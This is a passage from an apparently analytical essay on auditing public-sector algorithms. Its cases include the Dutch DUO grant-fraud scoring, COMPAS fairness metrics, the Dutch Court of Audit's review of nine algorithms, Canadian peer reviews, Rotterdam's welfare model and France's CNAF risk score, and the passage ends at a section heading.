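| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| Rated high risk | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Chosen for a check | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Visit found no misuse | 1,570 | 45.5% |
| Visit found misuse | 1,240 | 86.3% |

Compared with students of Dutch origin, students with a non-European background were 2.0 times as likely to be rated high risk, 6.2 times as likely to face a check, and 3.0 times as likely to get a visit that found nothing wrong. The scoring rule had this effect because vocational education and living close to one's parents look neutral but are more common among students with a non-European background, which makes them proxies for origin.

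Most of the disparity arose after the scoring, so an audit of the code alone would have missed most of it. Among students whom the rule had rated high risk, officials were 5.5 times as likely to choose someone with a non-European background as someone of Dutch origin. Explaining this disparity was outside the audit's scope, but Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice in individual officials and suggests that the working instructions may have caused it, since they excluded student houses from visits. Officials also considered whether a student was registered with relatives.

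A defender of the scheme could cite the last two rows of the table. Visits found misuse by about 60% of the students with a non-European background whom officials chose, but by only about 16% of the others, so officials might seem to have been too ready to visit everyone else. Algorithm Audit attributes the many findings against students with a non-European background largely to excessive checking. That explains why the group's share rose from 22% to 63%, but not why it rose further to 86% after the visits.

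However, the findings depended on the judgement of the visitors and of DUO, and nobody could test whether they applied the same standard to everyone. Officials had also selected students from the two groups differently, so the students visited were not typical of either group. DUO checked some students at random in 2014 and 2017, but too few to compare misuse by origin. Algorithm Audit is therefore right that the data cannot show whether students with a migration background misused the grant more often.

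Under European law, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The random samples were large enough to show that age and type of education did not predict misuse well enough, and that distance helped somewhat to predict it, but only at certain distances and only for students in higher education. The Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024) accepts that the discrimination had no justification. DataGuidance reports that the data protection authority also found that DUO had based its risk factors on "experience and common sense".

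The government apologised in March 2024. That November, after a court had excluded the evidence in one student's case because of the discriminatory selection, the minister decided to reverse every fine and repayment demand since 2012. This affects about 10,000 students and costs more than €47 million. The Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026) adds damages of €2,000 plus interest for those students and €500 for about 12,000 others who received only a visit. Paying and administering the damages will cost about €80 million, and the ministry hopes to finish in 2030. Students who did cheat will also receive money, because nobody can now use lawful evidence to identify them.

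Few auditors can get data on people's origin from a national statistics office. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for Algorithm Audit, tested a method that doesn't need such data in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool*. Their program repeatedly splits people into clusters with similar characteristics and looks for clusters with unusually many high-risk ratings. It sorted 214,599 students into three clusters. The profiling algorithm had rated 50% of students in the worst-affected cluster high risk, compared with 3% in the least affected. National statistics suggested that 41% of the worst-affected cluster had a non-European background, compared with 10% of the least affected.

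This result is encouraging but limited. The program received the same three facts that DUO's rule used, so it mainly rediscovered whom the rule targeted, which anyone could have learned by reading the rule. Connecting the cluster with origin still required outside statistics. The method would be more useful for a model too complicated for anyone to tell whom it targets by reading it. Holstege and colleagues present the method as a starting point for human experts, not as proof of discrimination.

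### COMPAS and the choice of error rate

Even with complete data on race and outcomes, auditors can disagree about whether a system is fair. The best-known example is *Machine Bias* (2016), in which Julia Angwin and colleagues at ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, examined COMPAS, the reoffending score at issue in *State v. Loomis*. They did not have the score's formula, but they used a public records request to get the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They then matched names and dates of birth with court records to see whom police arrested again within two years.

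ProPublica counted a medium or high score as a prediction that someone would reoffend.

| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate: rated medium or high, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate: rated low, among those who did reoffend | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Predictive value: reoffended, among those rated medium or high | 63.0% | 59.1% |

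ProPublica and Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, both had their arithmetic right but judged the tool by different standards. ProPublica concluded that it was biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely to be rated higher risk as white defendants who also did not. Northpointe replied that a given score should indicate the same likelihood of reoffending regardless of race, and that by this standard the two groups' results were close.

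The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) why they could not both be satisfied. If p is the share of a group that reoffends, the measures have to obey this equation:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − predictive value) / predictive value × (1 − false negative rate)

Suppose a tool had a predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 35% for both groups. Its false positive rate would be about 46% in the group where 51.4% of people reoffend, and about 28% in the group where 39.4% do. So when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool cannot equalise all three measures, and access to its code would not change that.

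The most important measure depends on what the score is used for. Where a false alarm can lead to someone losing their liberty or income, the false positive rate deserves the most weight, because it measures how often the score flags people who have done nothing to justify suspicion. But equalising that rate across races may require a different threshold for each, which could itself be unlawful. An auditor should choose the measure before seeing the results, explain the choice, and publish the results for the other measures too.

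The outcome data were also imperfect because they recorded arrests rather than crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the data exaggerate how often Black people reoffend. ProPublica also misapplied its two-year limit, which left too many reoffenders in the data. The economist Matias Barenstein found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) that this mistake inflated the reoffending rate and affected the predictive values but not the false positive and false negative rates. Barenstein could find the mistake because ProPublica had published its data, which few auditors of public bodies do.

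The analysis did not end the use of COMPAS, although Wisconsin's Supreme Court cited it two months later in *Loomis*.

### The people nobody checked

Institutions usually learn outcomes only for people they have already singled out. Holstege and colleagues report that DUO had outcomes for just 3,179 of the 298,882 students in its 2014 and 2019 data. If only 1% of the unchecked students misused the grant, there would be almost 3,000 undetected cases, nearly twice as many as the visits found. A risk score can therefore look successful simply because nobody checks the other people. Courts similarly cannot learn whether someone they kept in jail would have reoffended.

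Inspecting the model can show which groups a score targets, as journalists found with Rotterdam's welfare model, but it would not supply the missing outcomes. The most reliable way to get them is to check some people at random. About 460 random checks would be enough to estimate a misuse rate of around 5% to within two percentage points, though comparing groups would take considerably more. For comparison, DUO selected about 2,800 students for checks in 2014.

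Random checks burden people whom nobody suspects. For an intrusive check such as a home visit, an institution should keep the sample small and start with a letter or existing records where that is enough. But targeted checks also burden innocent people, and from the same groups each time. DUO has selected students at random since 2023, with exceptions for some vulnerable groups, while it works on a new procedure.

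## Audits built on documents

Data on outcomes take months or years to collect, and a system not yet in use has none, but its documents should exist from the start. An auditor can ask for the law that authorises the system, the design records, test reports, contracts and staff instructions, and compare them with a list of requirements and with one another. The Netherlands Court of Audit and Canada's peer reviewers mostly work this way.

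### Looking for gaps and contradictions

A requirement is useful if the institution could show with a document that it has met it. For example, an auditor can use a test report to check whether anyone compared error rates between groups before launch, but can't determine from any document whether the system is fair. For each requirement, the auditor asks for the relevant document and notes who wrote it, when, and which version of the system it covers. Dates matter because an institution can write a missing risk assessment after the auditor asks for it.

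Checking the documents against the list reveals gaps. Comparing them with one another can reveal contradictions, such as the two different methods named in the technical documentation for Nissewaard's fraud model. Suppose a city uses a model to flag applications for a rent subsidy. An official then checks each flagged application, which delays payment by six weeks. The auditor receives five documents:

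| Document | Date | Relevant content |
|---|---|---|
| Design record | 2022 | The score rises if income varies by more than 15% from month to month |
| Supplier contract | 2022 | The supplier retests the model after "significant changes", a term with no definition |
| Test report | March 2023 | The model wrongly flagged 4% of 6,000 valid applications from employees and pensioners |
| Amended city rules | January 2025 | Self-employed people may now apply |
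| Annual statistics | 2025 | 20,000 valid applications, 30% of them from self-employed people |

Every one of these documents could be accurate. Read together, they contain no evidence that anyone tested the model on self-employed people, and the design record gives a reason to expect trouble, because their incomes often vary. If the model still wrongly flags 4% of valid applications from everyone else, and x is the rate for self-employed people, then:

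overall rate = 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × x

If x, the rate for self-employed applicants, is also 4%, the overall rate is still 4%. If x is 20%, the overall rate is 8.8%, and 1,200 self-employed people a year wait six weeks unnecessarily. The auditor can't tell from the documents which figure is closer to the truth. The auditor should therefore report that the city has no evidence of how the model treats 30% of its applicants, and that the contract doesn't make clear who should have ordered a new test. This evidence doesn't support a finding that the model discriminates against self-employed people. A test on several hundred of their recent applications would give a reasonable estimate of x.

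### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit wrote the Dutch government's first basic list of requirements for algorithms for its report *Understanding algorithms* (2021). The following year, it applied the list to nine algorithms. It chose ones that had large effects on people or businesses and that it thought most likely to have problems, so the results are not an estimate of how government algorithms perform in general.

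The list, reprinted in *Algoritmes getoetst*, pairs each risk with a question. It covers governance, model and data, privacy, and IT management, and links ethical principles to questions throughout. The first three parts contain 47 questions. Some concern problems an outsider might not think of, such as a model that still uses last year's legal thresholds, or an organisation that depends on outside experts who left after building the model.

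Each organisation had to explain how it limited each risk and supply supporting documents. The auditors also interviewed staff. At least two auditors rated each safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective, and the whole team then discussed the ratings. The organisations could respond and send more documents before the ratings became final. If a safeguard was ineffective, the remaining risk was high unless the context or another measure reduced it. An algorithm failed if the remaining risk was high on any major element.

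| Task of the algorithm | Type | Result | Main problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging medical fitness to drive | Decision tree | Passed | |
| Matching traffic fines to vehicle owners | Data exchange | Passed | |
| Sending municipalities data for welfare checks | Data exchange | Passed | |
| Awarding rent allowance | Decision tree | Failed | Control of staff access |
| Assessing state pension claims | Decision tree | Failed | Control of staff access |
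| Assessing COVID-19 business support | Risk model | Failed | Control of staff access |
| Checking passport photos | Image recognition | Failed | Outsourcing, no privacy assessment, no insight into possible bias |
| Searching for foreign nationals already registered | Search function | Failed | Outsourcing, IT management |
| Forecasting where crime will occur | Learning algorithm | Failed | No privacy assessment, no check for bias |

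The three algorithms that passed were all technically simple. The six failures varied widely in seriousness. All six organisations lacked a clear view of whether only authorised staff could access or change the algorithm and its data. For three of them, this was the main problem. It matters because an unnoticed change to a pension rule could affect thousands of payments, but it is a different kind of problem from never having checked a crime forecast for bias.

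Many organisations also lacked basic evidence that their algorithms worked. Some treated the absence of error messages as proof that the computer had processed everyone's data correctly. The agency that paid COVID-19 support had not analysed the differences between what businesses applied for and what they received, so the auditors could not tell whether its decisions were right.

A contract can cause such gaps, as it did with the passport photo software. The National Office for Identity Data had outsourced the software without clear agreements and could not check whether it still worked properly. The auditors saw and broadly understood the models behind most of the nine algorithms, but neither they nor the office knew which variables this software used. The auditors warned that it might reject photos of people of some nationalities more often.

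The government answered in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2022) that the software checks only the size and position of the head, which do not depend on who the person is. However, it does this partly by measuring contrast between pixels, so it might still work less well on some faces. When an official accepts a photo that the software advised against, linked systems keep the photo and the official's reason for 16 years. An auditor could use these records to check whether officials overrule the software more often for some groups.

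### The dispute over the police algorithm

The state secretary for digitalisation asked the ministries' own information and privacy officers whether the six algorithms that failed the Netherlands Court of Audit's review could stay in use while the organisations fixed the problems. The officers said yes, and the state secretary accepted their assurance. The auditors called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying in *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022).

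According to the Tweede Kamer document, the justice minister defended the police in October 2022 by pointing out that the auditors had rated 23 of the police's safeguards as fully effective. The minister wrote that the police had taken most of the other measures but had not recorded them well enough. This defence has some merit, because a missing record does not by itself harm anyone. But an unrecorded measure can disappear when the person responsible changes jobs, and outsiders cannot confirm that it ever existed.

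Poor record-keeping also doesn't settle whether the system is biased. The minister argued that the crime data came mainly from residents' reports rather than police activity, which would limit the danger of officers finding more crime wherever the forecast sends them. That is plausible for burglary but less convincing for drug dealing, which the system also forecasts and which police often discover themselves. An inspectorate had read the system's code in 2021 and found it clear, but nobody can tell from the code whether past crime data are skewed. The police would have to compare the forecasts across neighbourhoods to find out.

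The migration side of the ministry questioned why a simple search function counted as high-risk, and said it used no data that could lead to bias. But a program that looks for similar personal details may produce more false matches for people whose names have several common spellings in the Latin alphabet. The ministry promised an analysis of the algorithm's impact.

### What Canada's peer reviewers read

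Canada requires peer reviews for systems above its lowest impact level. The Government of Canada guide suggests a long list of documents for these reviews, including records of the system's legal authority, staff training, the points where a person intervenes, the origin of the data, bias tests, audit trails, security assessments and the terms of any purchase. Departments should also volunteer weaknesses they already know about, such as incomplete training data.

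Reviewers have to assess these documents critically, but "without necessarily replicating the outputs". They should have access to the model "where possible", while source code is listed without that qualification. That priority suits a hand-coded program but should be reversed for machine learning, because a reviewer who has the code but can't run the model has to trust the department's accuracy figures.

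A reviewer working only from documents could easily notice that the rent subsidy model's test left out self-employed people. But if an analyst had swapped two columns and reported the error rates for the wrong groups, the report might still look sound. It would be sensible for reviewers to reproduce at least one important result, particularly for systems that can take away someone's income or liberty. They could find a mismatch between the department's data and its published figures without repeating every test.

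The final report separates minor issues from major ones, which often require substantial changes before launch. The report and the department's response go to the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme. The department must then publish the full report or, if it can justify withholding parts, a plain-language summary that it writes in consultation with the reviewer. The guide encourages the department to publish its response but doesn't require it. The public may therefore read the criticism only in the department's words and not learn what the department did about it. Publishing the reviewer's list of major issues word for word, with only sensitive details removed, would fix most of this.

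### What registers leave out

A public register of AI systems gives outsiders much less information, usually a few lines about each system. Most systems in Canada's federal register are for officials' own use, but Das and colleagues found little in it about how those officials use the output. The entries rarely describe how staff learn to interpret results or recognise errors. About a quarter do not specify what data the system uses.

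The border agency's Fuzzy Search tool, which helps flag high-risk travellers and goods, is a serious example. It draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register, but its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review its flags. An officer might be able to ignore a flag, or it might automatically lead to extra screening, and that difference matters more to a traveller than the search technique.

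Other entries present a system as more certain than it is likely to be. A tool for issuing social insurance numbers uses computer vision to verify identity documents "when certain criteria are met", but the entry does not give the criteria. Das and colleagues contrast such entries with those for pilot projects, which tend to be more open about uncertainty. This is unfortunate because people are more likely to depend on a system that has left the pilot stage.

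The register is also hard to check for completeness. Only 42 of more than 200 federal departments and agencies appear in it. Some of the others may use no AI, but the register does not show which had nothing to report and which failed to report. Chinook, the tool that condenses visa files, is not listed under that name. Das and colleagues also cite a finding that only 4% of 303 automated tools had a published government assessment. The Netherlands had a similar gap. Its public register contained 5% of the 433 systems counted in the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024).

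Das and colleagues studied the entries rather than the systems, and coding the text required interpretation. Officers may be trained even if an entry doesn't mention training, so an auditor who finds that omission should ask for the training manual and the instructions on handling a flag. If entries had a field for what officials must do with each output, departments could fill it in with a sentence or two, and outsiders would learn more from it than from another description of the technology.

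### Documents for bought-in language models

When a public body buys access to a large language model, most of the relevant documents belong to the supplier. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo issued on 11 December 2025, lists what US federal agencies must request whenever they invite bids for one:

| Required item | What it provides |
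|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | The developer's account of appropriate and inappropriate uses |
| Model, system or data card | Essential facts, often including a summary of training, known risks and test scores |
| Resources for users | Tutorials, guides and similar help |
| Feedback mechanism | A way to report outputs that break the memo's principles; a general inbox is enough |

An agency can ask for more if its planned use justifies it. The optional items include the standing instructions that shape the model's answers, the types of output that filters block, the methods and results of bias tests, and any changes made by a reseller. These would help an auditor much more than the required items. For example, a reseller's filter could stop a benefits assistant from answering questions about domestic violence, and that filter would not appear in the original developer's model card.

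OMB says agencies should avoid, where practicable, requiring suppliers to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. A cautious procurement officer will probably treat this as a reason not to ask for the weights, although it is not a ban. For most chatbots this may not matter much, because an auditor would learn more from good test questions than from the weights. It matters more if the agency needs to investigate a hidden fault or preserve the exact version of the model behind a disputed decision.

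A bigger limitation is that the memo exists to enforce two principles from a presidential order, that models should be truthful and ideologically neutral. A supplier could provide excellent evidence of how its model handles political questions without showing whether it gives disabled people correct advice on their benefits. OMB's separate rules for high-impact AI require testing before use, and an auditor should ask for those results too.

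The memo does give agencies some leverage. They should make the requirements a condition of payment, so that they can end the contract if a supplier refuses to correct a violation. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, and in May the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter on applying the memo. But OMB acknowledges that information tends to be scarcer the further a supplier is from the model's developer. When agencies buy through resellers, there may be no party to the contract who can answer their questions.

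### Missing authority, tests and responsibility

Documents are often the best evidence of whether an institution had the authority to use a system. A Dutch pilot scored the risk that people were misusing personal care budgets. According to *Algoritmes getoetst*, the results were promising, but the health minister halted the pilot because using the system nationally required a change in the law. Testing the algorithm could not have revealed this legal obstacle.

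Bateman and Powles (2021), in *Legal Audit of AI in the Public Sector*, examined authority more systematically. They graded the law governing four public systems from 0 to 4 on each of six criteria, one of which was whether specific legislation authorised the technology. All four scored 0 on that criterion, including Australia's "robodebt" scheme for automated welfare debts and live facial recognition by British police. The total scores, such as 8 out of 24 for robodebt and 4 for COMPAS, are less informative because they measure the legal protection people had, not how much harm each system did.

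Documents can also establish that nobody ordered a test or that nobody was responsible for acting on its results, as the passport photo contract shows, but they can't establish that a system behaves as described. The Dutch algorithm that sends municipalities data for welfare checks passed its audit. It compares benefit records with information on bank accounts, vehicles and student grants, and alerts the municipality when something may be wrong. Yet the government told parliament, in the Tweede Kamer document, that it had no figures on how often municipalities followed up these alerts or whether the alerts were correct. An algorithm can therefore meet a demanding list of requirements while nobody knows how often it casts suspicion on the wrong person.

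Reviewers can also be satisfied too easily when a file contains a warning and a reasoned reply. In 2020 researchers told the Dutch justice ministry that a risk tool called Oxrec used postcodes in a way that could lead indirectly to ethnic profiling. At the time, the ministry considered the scientific evidence for using neighbourhood and income sufficient. DutchNews.nl (2026) reports that an official later thought it very unlikely, but could not rule out, that the system had led to early releases or longer sentences. A reviewer in 2020 would have needed to test the tool, or at least read the underlying studies, to judge whether the ministry's reply was adequate.

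### The charge of audit-washing

Critics argue that weak audits can do harm. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses "audit-washing" for audits that falsely assure people that an organisation complies with laws and norms, and so help it continue harmful practices. It cites a privacy assessment that Google submitted to an American regulator. The assessment suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against the company several times during the period it covered. Such assessments measure a company against its own goals, which makes them easier to pass than an audit against an outside standard.

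Even a tough audit can end up this way if it has no consequences. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018, and the auditors' final report in 2020 was severe. But the company did not firmly commit to carrying out all the recommendations. The German Marshall Fund accepts that the auditors were independent and blames the lack of clear standards and of any means to enforce change.

Documentation audits are especially vulnerable because an institution can improve its result by writing better documents. If the Dutch minister was right that most of the police's shortcomings were failures to keep proper records, the police could correct most of them without changing any forecasts. They would then do much better in an audit, with no noticeable change for people living in the places the system singles out.

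The usual reply is that missing documents are themselves a finding. This is persuasive for public bodies. An institution that uses software to decide whose income to investigate should be able to show who authorised it, who tested it and who answers for its mistakes. If it cannot, it has failed in its duties even if the software is accurate. The reply also puts the burden of producing evidence on the institution, which can do so far more easily than a claimant can.

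However, the reply supports only the conclusions an auditor draws from gaps in the file. It does not justify treating a complete file as proof that a system works, and most of the false assurance comes from doing so. An auditor who finds nothing missing should test the claim that matters most to people's rights. For the Dutch welfare alerts, the auditor could trace 200 alerts to the municipalities that received them and count how many were correct.

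Gaps in documents can also have consequences. The Dutch benefits office stopped using a risk model in July 2020 because it did not meet data protection law, and its privacy assessment had not adequately described the risks or the safeguards. The data protection authority also found that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) warns that switching off an algorithm has drawbacks too, since officials must do more by hand and may miss misuse. Switching off a model that helps select people by nationality is still justified.

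## What auditors found when the code or model was opened

A few institutions have opened their systems to outsiders, some willingly and some under court order. For each finding, one can ask whether test queries, case records or documents would have revealed the same thing.

| System | What outsiders got | What they did not get |
|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam's welfare fraud model | Training code, performance reports, later the trained model, and the training data by accident | Whether each person in the data had broken the rules |
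| France's family-benefits risk score | Parts of old versions, then the full code and weights of the 2026 version | The version in use until the end of 2025 |
| New York City's forensic DNA software | The code, for one defence team in 2016 and for everyone in 2017 | The version from before a change in 2011 |
| Amsterdam's welfare pilot | Code, documents, and group totals from tests the city ran on request | Individual records |

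### Findings that came from the code

New York's DNA software provides the best argument for reading code. The city's crime lab developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) to interpret samples that contain DNA from several people, and used it in about 1,350 cases from 2011. Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019), in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, explain the calculation. FST compares two hypotheses, that the suspect contributed DNA to the sample and that only other people did:

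likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA results if the suspect contributed / probability of the DNA results if the suspect did not

A ratio above 1 is evidence against the suspect, and one below 1 is evidence in the suspect's favor. The program calculates a ratio at each of 15 places in the genome, called loci, and multiplies the ratios together.

Soon after the lab started using FST, staff noticed a fault in its mathematics, took it offline and had parts of it recoded. ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* reports that the lab put the new version through a "performance check" but did not tell the state commission that oversees the lab. For years the lab also refused to let defence experts examine the program. In 2016, a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered the lab to hand over the code in a gun possession case.

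Nathaniel Adams, an engineer working for the defence, found that the program contained a function the lab had never disclosed. The function adds up the population frequencies of the DNA variants found at a locus. If the total reaches 97% in any of the four ethnic groups the program uses, the function drops that locus from the calculation.

This can matter a great deal to a defendant. Suppose 14 loci give a combined ratio of 200, and the fifteenth gives 0.1 because the suspect's DNA fits badly there. The full calculation gives 20, which the lab would describe as "moderate" support for the prosecution. Without the fifteenth locus, the result is 200, or "strong" support, and the defence cannot know that anything is missing.

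Matthews and colleagues ran FST with and without the function on the lab's own 439 validation samples, and the function dropped data from 104 of them (23.7%). In 28,000 comparisons with people whose DNA was not in the sample, FST wrongly implicated the person 23 times with the function on and 23 times with it off. The function created about five false matches and removed about as many, so it mostly changed who was implicated. It also made the false matches look stronger, with nine of the 23 reaching at least "moderate" support, compared with five when it was off. The researchers conclude that the function skewed results towards implicating people whose DNA was not in the sample, though their counts are more mixed. They found no evidence that the lab meant to disadvantage defendants.

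A lab official said in 2017 that the change did not affect the program's method and so did not have to go to the commission. That is hard to accept because the change affected almost a quarter of the samples on which the commission had based its approval.

Without the code, a tester who had both versions of the program could still have noticed that something had changed. Ten validation samples chosen at random would have included at least one affected sample about 93% of the time. The tester would then have seen two different ratios for that sample, though not the 97% rule behind them. An honest change record sent to the commission would have been better still. But the lab didn't report the change and withheld the working program along with the code, so by 2016 reading the code was the only option left.

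Rotterdam's code included a test for bias that the city confirmed it had not used. From 2017 to 2021, the city scored its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients with a machine-learning model, built with help from the consulting firm Accenture, and each year investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues describe the test, a script that checks whether people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status are over-represented among the top 10% of scores. The city's handbook for its data scientists did not mention the script.

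Someone who read only the code might have given Rotterdam credit for that script. The journalists learned that it was unused because they also had the handbook and asked the city. An auditor without the code could have asked for the city's bias test results, and would have learned much the same thing if the city had none to send. Rotterdam says it suspended the model after similar internal assessments found bias that it could not remove, so the unused script doesn't mean that nobody ever checked for bias.

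France's national family-benefits agency, CNAF, scores households to help decide whose files its staff should check. In January 2026 it published the code of a new version with an explanatory note. In *Mémoire en observations*, a court filing for 15 organisations that want the score abolished, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh (2026) points out that one factor raises the score of households with a student child over 16. The age limit is in the code but not in the note. A tester could have found it by submitting two otherwise identical households, one with a student aged 15 and the other with a student aged 17, but only if they had thought to try those ages.

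This omission probably harmed nobody. But in a program that decides who gets money, such as Spain's BOSCO, people could miss out on a benefit because of a condition the description left out, and they would be unlikely to guess why.

### Findings that needed the model or the data

Rotterdam's training code was much less useful for finding out whom the model targeted. The model runs 315 facts about each person through 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions. The code that builds those trees would have been the same whether the finished model penalised the young or the old. The city's first release also ranked the variables by importance, but the ranking did not show whether a variable raised or lowered the score.

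It took the journalists nearly two years to get what they needed for their tests. Rotterdam eventually released the trained model but refused to share the training data, citing privacy. It sent charts of how each variable was distributed instead, but the web page that displayed them also contained the real records, without names or postcodes. The city later said that this should not have happened and asked the journalists to delete the data.

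With the model and the records, Braun and colleagues could run two tests. The first compared the scores of real groups, such as parents and non-parents. In the second, they copied the whole dataset, changed one fact for everybody, and scored both copies. The pairs of results are more informative than either test alone:

- Parents were about 1.7 times as common above the high-risk line as in the data overall. When the researchers made everyone the parent of one child and changed nothing else, the figure was only 1.09. Most of the disadvantage therefore came from other facts that tend to go with having children, such as a past relationship.
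- Women's scores were on average 0.01 higher than men's. When only sex changed, the gap grew to almost 0.02, so other differences between the women and men in the data had been hiding part of the effect.

An auditor with only case records would have had the first number in each pair and could easily have misread both. The language results were starker, with people 2.2 times as likely to cross the high-risk line if their Dutch was poor as if it was good, everything else being equal. Some of the invented people in these tests are unlikely to exist, such as a parent well over 60 with a young child, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

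To find all this, the journalists needed only to run the model on realistic records, not to look inside it. The city could have run it for them on its own computers. The finding therefore belongs with those from black-box tests, although a tester who had to invent 315 facts per person would have produced far less believable cases.

The training data also had a weakness that no query would have exposed. Only 52 people in it were under 27, while a representative set of the same size would have had about 880. Yet age was by far the most important variable, and the model had learned from those few examples to score young people as more suspicious. A chart of ages, which the city had meant to release, would probably have revealed the shortage without the accidental disclosure.

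In a later article for the Pulitzer Center, the reporters wrote that their access let them "prove ethnic and gender discrimination". They proved that the model gave people higher scores for being women or for speaking poor Dutch. But they lacked the labels recording who had broken the rules, so they could not tell whether the model wrongly flagged women more often than men. Discrimination in the legal sense also depends on whether the city could justify the difference. Their case is stronger on language, because the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selection by language to be indirect discrimination on grounds of origin.

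### The French score: readable weights, disputed effects

CNAF's score is much easier to read than Rotterdam's. It consists of two models, for months without and with a system that pre-fills people's income, and a further program that combines the two scores. The published code includes a coefficient for each factor, which anyone can convert to an odds ratio:

odds ratio = e^coefficient

An odds ratio of 1.5 multiplies the odds of the outcome by 1.5, compared with a household in the reference category. Suppose a household starts with a 2% estimated risk. It has a student child over 16 (odds ratio 1.5), receives between €200 and €1,400 a month in benefits (1.5), and gets more than €250 a month from the top-up for low-paid workers (2.7). If the effects simply multiply, as they do in an ordinary logistic regression:

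odds = (0.02 / 0.98) × 1.5 × 1.5 × 2.7 ≈ 0.124, so risk ≈ 11%

Together, three ordinary facts about a working family raise its estimated risk more than fivefold. Higher income lowers the estimate, with an odds ratio of 0.5 or less for a household with twice the minimum wage. The same odds ratios appear in an annex to CNAF's explanatory note, so that document would have been as informative as the code.

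Neither the code nor the annex shows who ends up with high scores. In October 2025, CNAF's statistics department used data on all 2024 claimants to compare households in the top 5% of scores with claimants as a whole. According to Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, single parents, particularly single mothers, were over-represented in the top group, as were households in which the claimant or partner came from outside the EU. Nationality is not among the factors that the filing criticises in the published weights, so reading the weights would not have uncovered this last gap, and finding it required claimant records.

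CNAF told the court that its own study was not reliable or significant. The claimants in the case answer that the study covered every benefit claimant, which rules out sampling error. They add that the agency checks about 1.9% of households a year because of a high score, so nearly all of those households fall within the top 5% of scores. This answer is good but incomplete, because the mix of people in the top 1.9% could differ from that in the top 5%. CNAF could settle the question by publishing the same comparison for the households it checked.

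The two sides also disagree about what the weights prove. The claimants consider it direct discrimination if a legally protected characteristic, such as family situation, has an odds ratio above 1. CNAF replies that it needs these facts anyway to calculate benefits. The claimants are right that using the number of children to set a payment is different from using it to select a family for a check. But their test alone is too simple to decide whether a score is justified, since a complicated claim may well contain more mistakes, including mistakes that cost the family money. CNAF (2026) says that the checks are also meant to identify money it owes to claimants. The relevant evidence would be the results of random checks. According to CNAF (2025), the agency's ethics committee expected a debate about random selection to be hard to avoid.

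The publication also left out the version at issue, the 2018 model that CNAF was using when the organisations asked it to drop the score in 2024. They already had the weights of the 2010 and 2014 versions, and in January 2026 they got those of the new one. CNAF was still withholding the 2018 version, so a family that staff had checked in 2023 could not read the rules applied to it. The claimants asked for that version on 28 January and adapted their case so that the court could also rule on the new one.

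By then, 25 organisations were asking the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, for a ban, according to *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (La Quadrature du Net, 2026). The anti-racism network ENAR (2026), which had joined the case, welcomed the publication but said transparency alone was not enough.

### Findings that needed neither

Some of the most damaging evidence in these cases was in ordinary documents. According to Rotterdam's internal reports, the model was only 50% better than picking people at random. Random checks in the city found some irregularity in about 21% of recipients, so if "better" refers to the rate of successful investigations, the model would have raised that rate to roughly 32%. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the model's performance curve for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing". That is a slight overstatement,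 but a city could have decided from the internal reports alone whether to put people through home visits.

In *Government by Algorithms at the Light of Freedom of Information Regimes*, Gutiérrez David (2023) compares three education disputes that fit the same pattern, and argues that information laws are useful partly because they cover specifications and outside audits as well as source code. All three cases support this, and in two of them the code was not what people most needed.

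France's national admissions platform, Parcoursup, matches school leavers with university courses after each university has ranked its applicants. The government published the platform's code in 2018, but the universities did not publish their ranking methods. A student could check that the platform had followed the rankings and still not know why a university had ranked them 900th. To find out, the student needed the university's criteria. In 2020 the Constitutional Council required universities to publish their criteria once admissions were over.

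After the government cancelled exams in England in 2020, the regulator Ofqual used a statistical model to adjust the grades that teachers had proposed. The model relied heavily on each school's past results, so a brilliant student at a school with a poor record was unlikely to get a top grade. Anyone could work this out from a description of the method, without the code. But Ofqual published its full technical account only on the day students received their A-level results, and the government abandoned the adjusted grades within a week. *The Inscrutable Code* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards, 2025) cites the affair as an example of how people often learn about such systems only after things have gone wrong.

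Italy's case is closer to New York's. The education ministry used a program to assign teachers to posts, and it sent some far from home while giving colleagues with fewer points the posts they wanted. The teachers could establish this by comparing results, in effect auditing case records, but finding out why it happened required seeing how the program worked. In 2017 a court in Rome ordered the ministry to give the code to a teachers' union. Gutiérrez David lists such arbitrary assignments among the harms that these systems have caused in education.

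### Amsterdam's open pilot

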